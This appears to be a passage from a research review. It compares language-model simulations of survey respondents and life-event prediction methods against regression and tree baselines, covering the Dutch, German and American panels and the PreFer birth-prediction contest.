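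*Beyond the Mean* (2026) shows the same split between populations and individuals more directly. Choi, Kim and colleagues simulated South Koreans who had rated true and false claims about COVID-19, and measured how much higher each person rated the true ones. Adding the answers of five randomly chosen respondents to the prompt cut the distance between the real and simulated distributions from 0.72 to 0.23, but the correlation between simulated people and their real counterparts rose only from 0.12 to 0.18. Leaving out the examples and asking about one claim at a time gave a worse match to the distribution (a distance of 0.48) but a better match to individuals (a correlation of 0.31).

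### Why agents that cannot change score well on change

Retrieval has a much weaker effect on the change score than on KL divergence. Compared with the profile alone, Event RAG improves the change score by 0.024 with Llama and 0.008 with Qwen, but worsens it with Ministral, from 0.361 to 0.469.

The profile agents are an odd baseline. Their prompt is the same at every wave and the model always picks its most probable answer, so their answers should not change in fifteen years. The same applies to the agents whose prompt adds a warning against stereotypes, and these did better than Event RAG on the change score with all three models.

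This is possible because the score covers both the answers and the changes in them. It penalises agents that give the wrong answer in both waves, even if they change as often as people do. A simulation that got every answer right in the first of two waves and then never changed, although 30% of people did, would score about 0.12, well below anything in the table. If half of the people changed, it would still score only about 0.22. Most of the error in the table therefore probably comes from answers that were wrong to begin with. LifeMem's lower score may likewise reflect better answers at each wave more than better-timed changes.

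Part of Ministral's bad result comes from the embedding model. Event RAG uses bge-m3, which Wang and colleagues describe as stronger than LifeMem's embedding model. LifeMem without its adapter uses the same retrieval procedure with its lighter model and scores 0.384, which is much better than Event RAG's 0.469 but still worse than the profile.

Retrieval can also make an agent's answers change when nothing relevant has happened to the person. New records arrive at every wave, so a different five may reach the prompt and lead the model to a different answer. The LifeMem experiments do not test this explanation, but Bang and colleagues measured a related kind of instability. When people answered the same political questions ten days apart, they moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Agents built on one open model, with the usual methods for making simulated people more diverse,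 did so in 15% to 18% of cases. The agents' instability came from drawing answers at random, which LifeMem does not do.

Some of the change in the human answers is spurious too. Understanding Society moved a growing share of its interviews online from wave 7, and people answer differently online than to an interviewer. A perfect simulation of the people would not reproduce this part of the data unless it also simulated how each interview was conducted.

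### Which memory does the work

Removing the adapter and the event store in turn shows that both contribute, though unevenly. In the British survey, the adapter alone gives a lower KL divergence than the store alone with every model. In the American survey, Add Health, the store alone does better with Llama and Qwen, and removing Qwen's adapter makes no significant difference to any measure. This reversal might be because Add Health has about three times as many life-event questions per wave, so its store holds more information.

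The adapter improves the change score more consistently than the store does. Compared with the profile, the adapter alone improves the score by 0.027 with Llama, 0.017 with Ministral and 0.024 with Qwen. The store alone improves it by 0.029 with Llama and 0.006 with Qwen, but worsens it by 0.023 with Ministral. LifeMem's success is therefore weak evidence that dated retrieval makes simulated people change more realistically.

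It is also unclear what the adapter learns. Training on hundreds of a person's answers could teach the model about that person's life, but it could also teach habits of answering, such as avoiding the extremes of a scale, or just that real people give a wider range of answers than the model does by default. An adapter trained on a stranger's answers would help separate these possibilities, as Random Event does for the prompt, but neither the main comparison nor the ablation includes one. Wang and colleagues show that different people's adapters grow further apart from wave to wave, but this is expected when each trains on different data, whether or not the resulting agents resemble the right people.

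### Longer prompts and their cost

Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot take in a life history through a prompt alone. They tested this on Add Health by varying the number of retrieved records from 1 to 180. Results improved up to about 40 records and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while LifeMem did better with only five records. This is good evidence against simply retrieving more records with a small model, but the test did not measure change between waves, and 180 records is about as many as Add Health collects in a single wave.

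The Full History baseline also leaves out part of the history, because it allows about 12,000 characters for events and drops the oldest first. If a typical record is as long as the sentence about sleep, about 200 records would fit, or a little over three waves of the British survey. All 919 would take roughly 14,000 tokens, which Llama-3.1-8B can read in one prompt. Even when truncated, Full History had a better change score than both Profile and Event RAG with all three models. The obvious next test would be a prompt containing the whole history, with a date on every line.

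With Llama on the British survey, LifeMem takes 155 milliseconds per question, compared with 71 for Profile, 318 for Full History and 956 for Event RAG. Event RAG's heavier embedding model probably accounts for most of its time, so its result is weak evidence about the speed of retrieval in general. LifeMem also has to train the adapters, which takes 2.6 seconds per person per wave on one graphics processor, or about an hour for 100 people over fifteen waves and six and a half days for all 14,104 eligible respondents.

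Adapters also pose a privacy risk because they may have memorised what respondents said, so Wang and colleagues do not release theirs.

### The right amount of change in the wrong people

All four measures pool the respondents, so none of them can show whether a particular agent resembles its own person. Suppose 100 people say in two successive waves whether they care for a relative. Ten say yes both times, eighty say no both times, and ten change from no to yes. A simulation gets everyone right in the first wave, but in the second it changes ten of the eighty to yes and leaves everyone else the same. Its change score is a perfect 0, although it is wrong about twenty people in the second wave. A simulation in which nobody changed would be wrong about only ten people but would score worse, at about 0.04.

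The first simulation is still better for some purposes. A planner who wants to know how many people will become carers needs an accurate total, regardless of which agents become carers. But to support the claim that agents change *because* of their life events, a simulation must have the right people change at about the right time. For example, someone whose mother has had a stroke should be more likely to become a carer than someone whose mother is well.

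Bang and colleagues show that a simulated population can be realistic with little information about the individuals in it. They gave each simulated person invented traits, including a level of interest in politics and some disagreements with their own party, drawn at random without using the real respondent's answers. Combined with adjustments that made the answers more consistent and matched them to published totals, these traits brought the correlations between opinions closer to those in real surveys than any rival method did at the same level of consistency. With one model, the agents also changed sides in 7.4% of cases, about as often as people. Because the agents' disagreements with their party were invented, there was no reason to expect them to match those of the real respondents.

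A simulation can match a population's average and still predict its individual members poorly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports this for an American health and nutrition survey, where the model could not distinguish people with the same demographic profile. LifeMem's event store should help, since two nurses of the same age rarely have the same history. Wang and colleagues could check whether it does without collecting new data, because they already pair each agent's answer with the real respondent's when they exclude invalid answers. They would need to score each person separately, as studies of Dutch and German survey panels have done.

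## Dutch and German survey panels: past answers compared with demographic profiles

Researchers often call a simulation of one particular person a digital twin. To find out what a person's earlier answers add to the simulation, they can give the same model two prompts, one with only the person's demographics and one that also includes some of those answers.

### Dutch respondents before and after 2023

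The LISS panel repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households, using recurring core questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and politics, and one-off surveys on particular topics. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from answers given before 2023 and tested them against the same people's answers from 2023 on. In the core task, the model had to predict people's 2023 core answers using their earlier one-off surveys. In a second task, it had to predict their answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024 using their latest core answers.

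Each task used a sample of 500 people that matched the panel's mix of age, gender and household type. Within each group, the researchers picked those who had answered the most questions, so their archives are unusually full.

The researchers compared four prompts. The first contained only a static profile of 34 background variables, such as age, household composition and income bracket. The second added a summary of up to 1,500 words that GPT-5.4 had written from the person's earlier answers. The third and fourth also added some of those answers verbatim, chosen by shared words in the third and by embedding similarity in the fourth. Neither search considered when an answer was given. The model handled up to 20 questions at a time, and the search returned as many earlier answers as there were questions, ranked by similarity to the whole batch. An answer that was highly relevant to one question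 could therefore be left out in favor of one that was vaguely relevant to all of them.

These are the core-task results for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the three models. Exact match is the share of answers the model got exactly right. The distance measures how much simulated and real people's answers differ in their spread over the options, and is 0 if the two spreads are identical.

| Prompt | Exact match | Distance |
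|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.515 | 0.365 |
| With summary | 0.528 | 0.339 |
| With summary and answers chosen by shared words | 0.536 | 0.305 |
| With summary and answers chosen by embedding | 0.534 | 0.301 |

The best prompt predicted about two more answers per hundred correctly than the background variables alone, and the summary accounts for more than half of that gain. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gained 2.4 points. GPT-5.4 scored 0.478 with no information about the person, so background, summary and retrieved answers together added about five points. The distance fell by a much larger proportion, 18%, so the personal records improved the realism of the population more than the accuracy of predictions about its members.

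Retrieval helped even less in the second task. Gemini scored 0.458 with the background variables and 0.467 with the summary, but adding retrieved answers lowered its score to about 0.46.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether the simulated people fell into the same groups as the real ones. They clustered the real and simulated respondents separately by similarity of answers, then measured how well the two groupings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance. In the core task, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt scored 0.011 or less. The exception, Claude prompted with answers chosen by shared words, scored 0.133 with a wide margin of error. A researcher who used the core-task simulations to identify types of voter or household would mostly get groups unrelated to the real ones. Agreement was better in the second task, reaching 0.316.

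Adding information about the person to the prompt improved the simulated distributions most for questions about religion and ethnicity and questions about economic situation. Questions about personality and about social integration and leisure remained difficult. The models were most accurate on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and for people who usually give common answers. Correct answers in these cases are weak evidence for memory, since a model can guess the common answer without any record of the person.

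### Sixty ways to simulate the same Germans

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made a larger comparison in *Synthetic Personalities*, using the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), which has interviewed households since 1984. They took 949 questions from the 2023 wave, used 38 as demographic background and 728 to build the simulated respondents, and held back a random 183 for testing. The model therefore had to predict missing answers within one round of interviews, whereas Jia and colleagues had a model predict later answers.

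The experiment tested three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) with five amounts of information, presented in two formats, both with and without reasoning before the answer. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations, or cells. Every cell simulated the same 500 people, producing about 2.1 million answers in total.

Kinzinger and Hartmann scored the answers by accuracy and by correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit on ordered scales, so predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 earns 0.833. Correlation is calculated for each question and measures whether people who gave higher answers also have simulations that gave higher answers. A model that predicts the average for everyone can be fairly accurate, but its correlation is zero because its predictions don't vary from person to person.

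Using the full record instead of demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average, and correlation by 0.22. Gemma had the highest accuracy, at 78.8%, and Qwen had the highest correlation, at 0.590. For both results, the model used the complete record in its original wording and reasoned before answering. Without any personal information, Qwen scored 65% to 66%.

The gains leveled off as the record grew. Kinzinger and Hartmann added the 728 answers a quarter at a time, starting with the questions on which Germans differ most. The first quarter did not improve accuracy on average, while the second and third accounted for 4.3 of the 5.2 points gained. The last quarter added only 0.006 to the correlation, and in Gemma's most accurate version it lowered the correlation from 0.542 to 0.502. Adding the answers in random order worked as well, so the number of answers mattered more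 than which ones came first. These randomly chosen answers all belonged to the right person, unlike the random events in the LifeMem experiment.

The full record raised accuracy over demographics by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions, those Qwen answered least accurately without personal information. It added 2.2 points on the easiest third, because the model was already close to 90% accuracy there. A personal history therefore helps most when someone's answer differs from the usual one, although the Dutch simulations also scored worst on such questions.

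### Raw answers or a written summary

A prompt can include a person's archive as the original questions and answers or as a summary that a model has written from them. In the German data, the original answers gave better accuracy than the summary in all six comparisons that used the complete record. The advantage ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen to 9.8 for Ministral, both without reasoning. However, the original answers took up nearly 15,000 tokens per person, compared with about 5,400 for the summary.

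One respondent chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary says that she does not react annoyed, which is true but no longer distinguishes her from someone who chose the second-lowest option. The choice of format hardly affected the correlations, which suggests that the original wording helps the model choose the right point on the scale more than it helps it tell people apart.

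The ranking is the same in the American dataset *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 people answer 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Simulations given the full text of these answers scored 71.7% on held-out questions, compared with 68.0% for those given a summary.

A well-designed summary can reverse this result. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) divided each person's summary into background, decision-making style, and values. On 100 people from the same dataset, these summaries beat the full transcript by 1.27 points with one small OpenAI model and 1.19 with another. Most of the advantage came from questions about whether the person would buy a product at a given price, which made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally,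 the advantage stayed significant with only one of the models.

The useful part of their summary was the section on values, which drew on budgets, attitudes to risk and earlier statements about what the person would pay. So a summary can work well if its writer knows what kind of question will be asked, but an archive of the original answers can be kept without knowing this.

Summaries may also misrepresent people whose beliefs change. Jia and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to extract stable patterns and not to summarise individual answers, so a summary might describe a respondent who lost her faith in 2019 as moderately religious, or leave religion out. None of these experiments tested summaries on people who had changed their minds.

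### Why the full record added so little in America

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Simulations given a participant's full record scored 0.748 for accuracy, which was not significantly different from the 0.746 scored by those given 14 demographic facts. The model scored 0.734 without any information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629.

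The record did raise the correlation between simulated and real answers from 0.145 to 0.197. It therefore contained some information that the demographics lacked, but too little to bring the simulated answers noticeably closer to the real ones. The German correlations were up to three times as high.

The most likely reason is how closely the test questions were related to those in the record. Because Kinzinger and Hartmann split one survey at random, many of the held-out questions are closely related to ones the model could see. A person's answers about renting a flat, for instance, can be used to infer a lot about other features of their housing. Over half of the held-out German questions concern migration and integration, housing or employment, and under 4% concern attitudes, values or personality. The American record, by contrast, consists largely of personality tests, and the new studies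 asked participants to react to material they had not seen before.

The Dutch tasks fall in between, since they used different questionnaires from a later date but still asked ordinary survey questions. The gains from adding people's own answers to their demographics follow the same order:

| Study | What the model had to predict | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Other questions from the same wave | 5.2 points on average |
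| Jia and colleagues, core task | Later answers to core questionnaires | 2.1 to 2.4 points |
| Jia and colleagues, second task | Later surveys on new topics | 0.4 to 1.3 points with retrieval |
| Peng and colleagues | New experiments | 0.2 points, not significant |

The comparison is rough because the Dutch figures count only exact matches and the studies used different models. Peng and colleagues also had less room for improvement, since their model did better without personal information than Qwen did on the German questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann offer a related explanation, that each answer in the German panel reveals more about how a person differs from others than a personality-test answer does.

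If closeness to the record matters this much, some of the benefit may come from matching similar questions. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this by comparing language models with a program that uses embedding similarity to find the most similar question the person has already answered, then derives the new answer from it. In two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles, the language models usually beat the program, but in one survey they only matched it when given fewer of the person's answers.

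### Adding the date and the news

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dates. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, came closer, using a survey of Americans conducted in 16 waves between April 2020 and January 2021. People's circumstances and worries changed quickly during those months, so knowing the date ought to help. Zhang and Ma gave each simulated person demographics from the first wave and other answers from the wave being simulated. They then added the survey date, a description of the pandemic at that time (its severity, unemployment, restrictions and major events), both, or neither.

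Across all 16 waves, neither addition consistently improved DeepSeek V4-Flash's predictions. For the tenth wave, in August 2020, Zhang and Ma tried twelve prompts on four models, including some with false dates or a made-up pandemic. For three models, accuracy varied by no more than half a point between prompts. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse with invented events or a date in the past. When asked, the models could usually identify the date and events in their prompts, so they had not simply overlooked them.

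Zhang and Ma conclude that models detect information about time but give it little weight when they answer as a particular person. Another explanation is that the prompt already contained the person's answers to other pandemic questions from the same wave. An answer about how worried she is about infection, for example, already gives the model much of the information that the date could add.

The experiment also dated only the interview, not the individual records. Each simulated person had survey answers from only one wave, so dating the records would have exposed few outdated answers. The result is good evidence that adding the current date and some news does not make simulated people's answers change over time, but it provides little evidence about whether dated histories would.

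### Repeating the last answer

The simplest way to predict someone's answer to a survey question is to repeat their last answer to it. Most studies of simulated respondents don't report how accurate this method would be, which makes it hard to judge how much their models add to it.

Suppose that 100 people say every year whether they trust parliament, and that 85 give the same answer as last year. A model with only their demographics predicts 55 answers correctly. Given an archive that includes last year's answers, it predicts 80 correctly, which is still fewer than the 85 it would get by repeating last year's answers. Repeating those answers would also be wrong for all 15 people who changed their minds, because it relies on outdated information. The more stable an attitude is, the better a model with an archive scores on this kind of test, and the less we can learn from the test about belief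 change. A more informative test would score those 15 people separately and count how often the model invents a change among the other 85.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that a model's accuracy on individuals means little unless we know how accurate a simpler predictor is on the same people. It compares language models with four such predictors: the most common answer to each question, a lookup by demographic group, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. However, none of the four uses the person's earlier answers.

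Jia and colleagues left out baselines such as the most common answer because these require the answers the model is supposed to predict. That objection doesn't apply to a person's own answer from before 2023, which the panel should often have because core questions recur. Kinzinger and Hartmann could likewise have used earlier answers to many of their questions as a baseline, since their panel has run for four decades. The change score in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* also lacks this baseline. Peng and colleagues could not have used it because their questions were new.

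The prompts in the Dutch core task and the German study did not contain earlier answers to the test questions, so the gains are not due to copying. The results may also understate how accurate a simulation would be in practice, where the archive would normally include such answers.

Toubia and colleagues asked people the held-out questions again about two weeks later. The two sets of answers agreed by 81.7%, while the simulations scored 71.7% on the same measure. Researchers usually treat the higher figure as a ceiling because they don't expect a simulation to match people better than people match themselves. But where an earlier answer exists, simply repeating it would also score 81.7%, ten points more than the simulation.

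The most direct test is *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), which asked GPT-5.4 to predict how optimistic the chief financial officers of particular companies had been about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100, in surveys from 2002 to 2025. When available, the prompt included up to twelve of the person's scores from the previous three years, their average, and the model's earlier forecasts for that person. For the same set of responses, forecasts based only on a company profile explained about 10% of the variation in the real scores. Forecasts based only on the person's history explained 31%, and adding the company profile and a web search raised this to 38%. Within a given calendar quarter, simulated executives without any earlier answers showed only about 25% of the real spread of opinion, while those with a history showed 90%.

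To test whether the model was just repeating the last score, Graham and colleagues ran a regression on 1,980 responses from people who had also answered in the previous quarter. With both predictors included, the real score was 0.52 points higher for each extra point in the model's forecast and 0.22 points higher for each extra point in the person's last answer. When the researchers removed each company's and each quarter's average to isolate unusual ups and downs, these figures fell to 0.29 and 0.17. The model's forecasts therefore track, to some extent, when a particular executive is more optimistic than usual. This is better evidence that a model can match changes in people's answers than any of the panel studies offer.

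The result does not hold for expected revenue growth, where the forecast added nothing significant among people who had answered in consecutive quarters. The comparison also favours the model, which received up to twelve earlier scores, while the regression controlled for only one. Since any single answer is partly noise, an average of several often predicts the next one better than the latest does. Removing each company's long-run average corrects part of this problem, but doesn't account for slower changes in outlook over a year or two. A fairer baseline would be a regression that receives all twelve scores, and researchers have tested models trained on life events against baselines of that kind.

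## Predicting births and next life events: dated histories compared with regression inputs

Two studies from 2026 compared flat inputs with dated life histories and got different results. In a Dutch contest to predict births, models given the histories did no better than decision trees with about a hundred variables. In a German experiment on predicting the next event in a person's life, a language model trained on dated histories did better than every method it was compared with. Its advantage was small in predicting what would happen and much larger in predicting when.

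### What one row leaves out

Logistic regression is the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates the probability *p* that someone will, for example, have a child in the next three years:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each *x* is one value in the person's row, such as age or number of children. Each *b* is a weight that the program fits using data from people whose outcome is known. A sum of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a sum of −1.4 means about 20%.

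Two invented women, Clara and Dina, are both 34 at the end of 2020. Clara had a child in 2009, divorced in 2013 and married again in 2019. Dina married in 2016 and had a child in 2018. If the columns are age, sex, education, marital status and number of children, both women have the same row: 34, female, degree, married, one child. A regression gives them the same probability whatever its weights, and so would a more powerful model given the same row.

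An analyst can distinguish them by adding a column for years since the last birth, which is 11 for Clara and 2 for Dina. Suppose their shared inputs contribute 0.6 to each woman's sum and each year since the last birth subtracts 0.3. Dina's sum is then 0 and her probability 50%, while Clara's sum is −2.7 and her probability 6%. The figure for Clara is probably too low, because she has just remarried and may want a child with her new husband. Another column, for a marriage in the last two years, with a weight of 1.5, would raise her probability to 23%.

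For this question, the two hand-made columns restore much of the information the row had lost, but neither would help much in predicting whether Clara will change jobs. The analyst also has to choose the shape of each effect. With a single weight on the youngest child's age, the predicted chance of another child falls steadily from the day of the last birth, but the actual chance starts near zero, rises for a few years and then falls. The analyst can instead replace the age with categories, one for each year. Tree models find such cut-off points automatically.

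Some histories are much harder to put into columns. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, give the example of James, who grows up with his parents in Amsterdam, moves to Leeuwarden alone in June 2019, and returns that December to live with Lisa, who has always lived in Amsterdam. The story is easy to follow, but fitting it into one row takes many arbitrary decisions. The flat file that the organisers of the Dutch contest prepared gave each person's household type only at the end of 2019 and the end of 2020. James was living with Lisa on both dates, so the file would not show that he had lived alone.

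Verhagen and colleagues instead have a program write a "book of life" for each person from government records. The text lists dated entries for households, addresses and jobs, and can include the books of partners or coworkers. A language model can read it without anyone deciding in advance which intervals matter.

### Predicting Dutch births

The PreFer contest tested whether this extra detail improves predictions. Contestants used data up to 2020 on Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 to predict who would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict* that 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models for the LISS survey panel. The panel data included 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing. Twelve teams then worked with government registers covering almost six million people. The registers contain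 exact dates for marriages, moves and changes of household, many going back to 1995.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 score of 0.59. The table also shows AUC where available. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had a child above a randomly chosen person who did not.

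| Data | Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Logistic regression on basic demographics | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Register | Boosted trees | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Register | Transformer trained on life sequences | 0.57 | |
| Register | Language model fine-tuned on books of life | 0.57 | |
| Survey | Logistic regression on basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Survey | Logistic regression on stated intentions | 0.64 | 0.85 |
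| Survey | Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The winning register model used about 100 variables, mostly from the organisers' flat file, plus some about relatives and partners. That file mainly described people as they were in 2020, but it included the number of children and the age of the youngest, so it already contained the interval that distinguishes Clara from Dina.

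The transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, followed the example of life2vec (2023), which treated dated Danish records as sentences in an artificial language. According to *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), life2vec predicted early death and some aspects of personality better than mortality tables, logistic regression and recurrent networks, but could not generate future events. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke, was quoted in Scientific American as saying she would not place much confidence in its forecasts of individual deaths.

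The transformer in the PreFer contest predicted slightly less well than the tree-based models, even though it learned from about 19 million life sequences, which also covered parents and partners, and its team had extra computing time after the deadline. This is the clearest evidence in the contest that a full dated sequence adds little to a well-constructed row of input variables when predicting whether someone will have a child within three years.

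The language model's 0.57 is harder to interpret because its input included another model's prediction. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on books that listed a person's demographics, latest household and last ten addresses. Each book also included a short phrase giving the probability of a birth according to a boosted-tree model trained on the organisers' flat file. The team attributes most of the score to that phrase, and the language model did worse without it in the team's own tests. When the books instead contained the winning tree model's prediction, the language model scored only 0.50, although that prediction alone scored 0.59.

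Satish, Hafner and colleagues report in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* that books without a tree's prediction still beat a simple demographic benchmark. That benchmark used only age and sex, according to Ananthaswamy in *The Book of Life*. The experiment was a modest test of the idea, because it used a small model from 2024 and computing limits kept each book to about three pages. A larger model with longer books might do better, as the team expects.

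A flaw in the data may have raised the scores slightly. Statistics Netherlands sometimes infers that two people were living together from a child they had later, so the 2020 household records could contain clues about births in early 2021. Without the people this could affect, the trees score 0.58, the transformer 0.56 and the language model 0.54.

Averaging the predictions of the five best register models, including the transformer and the language model, did not improve the score. All five missed the same 21% of people who had a child. This suggests that the dated histories contained little that the flat file lacked. Otherwise, the models given them should have identified different people as future parents, and averaging should have helped.

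### Asking people about their plans

The best models appear to triple the F1 score of the demographic regressions, but much of the difference comes from the probability cut-off used to predict a birth. The regressions predicted a birth only when its probability exceeded 50%. Only 15% of people in the register had a child, so few had a predicted probability that high, and the register regression found just 12% of the births. Several teams, including the register winners, chose a cut-off that maximised F1. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, and in the register it improved from 0.79 to 0.89.

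Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether they expected to have more children and how soon. A logistic regression with only these answers scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. The best model scored 0.76 with 86 variables, but fell to 0.65 when Sivak and colleagues removed all the variables about intentions. Another team's model, which selected its inputs from thousands of variables, fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

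That team had made its own history variables by calculating the trend in each person's household income and counting how often their housing, education and marital status had changed. It found that the most useful variables consistently came from 2017 or later, so it dropped the older waves. A recent answer about plans was more useful for predicting births than a long record of changes, perhaps because people consider their own history when they say what they want.

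The best register model was trained on four million people and a survey model on 1,688, but when both were tested on the survey's test group, the register model had the larger squared error (0.12 compared with 0.09). Some of the difference may be because the survey model's training data came from the same panel as the test group. The F1 scores for the two sources are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample.

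The winning survey team also used dates to get more training examples. It moved the task back three years, using answers from before 2018 to predict births from 2018 to 2020, which tripled its training data. A flat model can therefore benefit from a dated archive even if its input contains no dates.

No model could have predicted every birth. Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest F1 score a model could reach by simulating people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, while chance determined how soon they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. The limit was 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit is probably lower, since the simulated people never changed their minds or separated. Even so, the register models score far enough below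 it that better information could still improve their predictions.

### Predicting the next event and its date

The German experiment used the Socio-Economic Panel, which also supplied the data for Kinzinger and Hartmann's survey twins. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) selected 65,606 people with at least ten recorded life events and kept a fifth for testing. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on the rest. LifeSentence uses a single adapter trained on all of them, whereas LifeMem trains a separate one for each person.

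The prompt contains a person's entire recorded history up to some point. Every event has a date, an age and details such as the occupation or type of school, and further lines give yearly income, job prestige and satisfaction with life and health. The model must predict the person's age at the next event and the event's type, out of 20 possibilities including marriage, job change, diagnosis and death.

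The table shows how often each model was right. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two, and the last gives the average error in years when the model predicted the event type correctly. The GRU is a recurrent network, an older design that reads events one at a time.

| Model | Type correct | Type and age correct | Age correct, given correct type | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
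| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 57% | 1.15 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 26% | 1.78 |
| GRU | 56.5% | 13.8% | 24% | 2.23 |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 16% | 2.22 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 50.4% | 8.8% | 17% | 2.81 |

LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better than XGBoost at predicting the type of event, but more than twice as likely to get both type and age right. The GRU and the small transformer received the events in order, with ages, but still did worse than XGBoost, whose input was a flat row of variables. So here too, order and dates were not enough by themselves to give better predictions.

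The size of the timing gain depends partly on how the baselines predicted ages. XGBoost used one model for the type of event and another for the age, so its predicted age was the same whether the predicted event was a birth or a retirement. Logistic regression worked the same way, with a linear regression for the age. The linear regression and the neural networks minimise squared error, as XGBoost does by default, which pushes forecasts towards the average. If the next event comes after one year for half of the people with a certain history and after nine years for the other half, the forecast with the smallest squared error is five years, which is never right. A forecast of one year is exactly right half the time, although both forecasts are wrong by four years on average. A language model that writes out the most probable age therefore has an advantage when only exact answers count. But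 the language model's average error was also smaller, so it did place events more accurately.

The baselines also received less information. XGBoost's row included counts of each type of event, the types of the last two events, the time since the last one, and the latest income and satisfaction scores. It gave the time since the last birth only if that birth was the latest event, as it is for Dina. For Clara, the row would show that she has had a child but not when. No baseline received the details of events, such as the type of school, which is very useful for predicting timing because primary school and an apprenticeship each last a fairly predictable number of years. Liu and colleagues attribute much of LifeSentence's success to what the language model learned before fine-tuning, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the additional details.

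Some retirement dates were predictable because the researchers assigned retirement at exactly 67 to anyone without a record of retiring earlier. Other events, such as the end of military service, follow fixed schedules in real life. When the researchers gave LifeSentence a type of event and asked when it would next happen, its average error rose to 4.23 years. An error of that size would often put a birth on the wrong side of PreFer's three-year limit.

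LifeSentence's lead over XGBoost in predicting event types was larger when histories had gaps. With up to two events hidden, LifeSentence was right in 53.9% of cases and XGBoost in 43.7%. With a block of five to ten years missing, they were right in 45.5% and 36.3%. The language model can probably fill in some of what is missing, since in a separate test it correctly identified the type of a silently deleted event 83% of the time.

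### Why the results differ

The two studies' findings on which events will happen differ less than their headline results suggest. In PreFer, sequence models came within 0.02 of the best trees, and LifeSentence had only a small advantage in predicting event type when histories were complete. Its large gain was in predicting timing, which hardly mattered in PreFer because a birth in January 2021 counted the same as one in December 2023.

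The competing models were also stronger in PreFer, where dozens of teams tried to find the best variables for one question, drawing on what demographers know about births. Liu and colleagues built their baselines with one general set of variables for 20 types of event. A specialist in German careers could surely have improved those baselines, perhaps by adding the time spent in the current job and the usual length of each type of training. Giving a model the dated text has the advantage of avoiding this work, which would be considerable if repeated for every type of event.

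Text may help most when there are many possible outcomes with meaningful names. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on survey records rewritten as résumés, which helped predict people's next occupation better than all earlier models. Such a model already has some information from its original training about which jobs a nurse might move to. That kind of knowledge is less useful for answering a yes-or-no question about births.

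### Agents that retrieve without training

LifeSentence differs from an agent like Anna's mainly because it learned from the lives of 52,485 other people, including what happened to them next. The PreFer models learned from up to four million. An agent that only retrieves records has one person's history and whatever its language model learned in general training. Liu and colleagues did not test Mistral without fine-tuning, so their results can't show how much a dated history helps a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. They gave the model the full history, and neither study tested selecting a few records by embedding similarity.

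The reordering test shows more clearly what dates contribute. Liu and colleagues removed all ages and years from people's life events, shuffled the events, and had LifeSentence put them back in order. It ordered more than 90% of event pairs correctly. Life events therefore usually follow an order predictable enough that a trained model can often do without dates. Dates matter more for the length of the intervals between events and for lives that depart from the usual order.

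An agent can apply a lesson from the regressions without any training by having its program calculate intervals, such as "two years since the last birth", and put them in the prompt. The model then does not have to work them out from scattered records. The program would have to calculate the intervals after choosing the records for a question, because an interval written into the archive becomes outdated.

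The archive should also include stated plans, but they need dates even more than events do. "Hopes to have a child within two years" refers to a different period if Dina said it in 2016 than if she said it in 2020. Plans also vary in reliability. In the Dutch survey, people who hoped for a child within three years were considerably less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within one or two.

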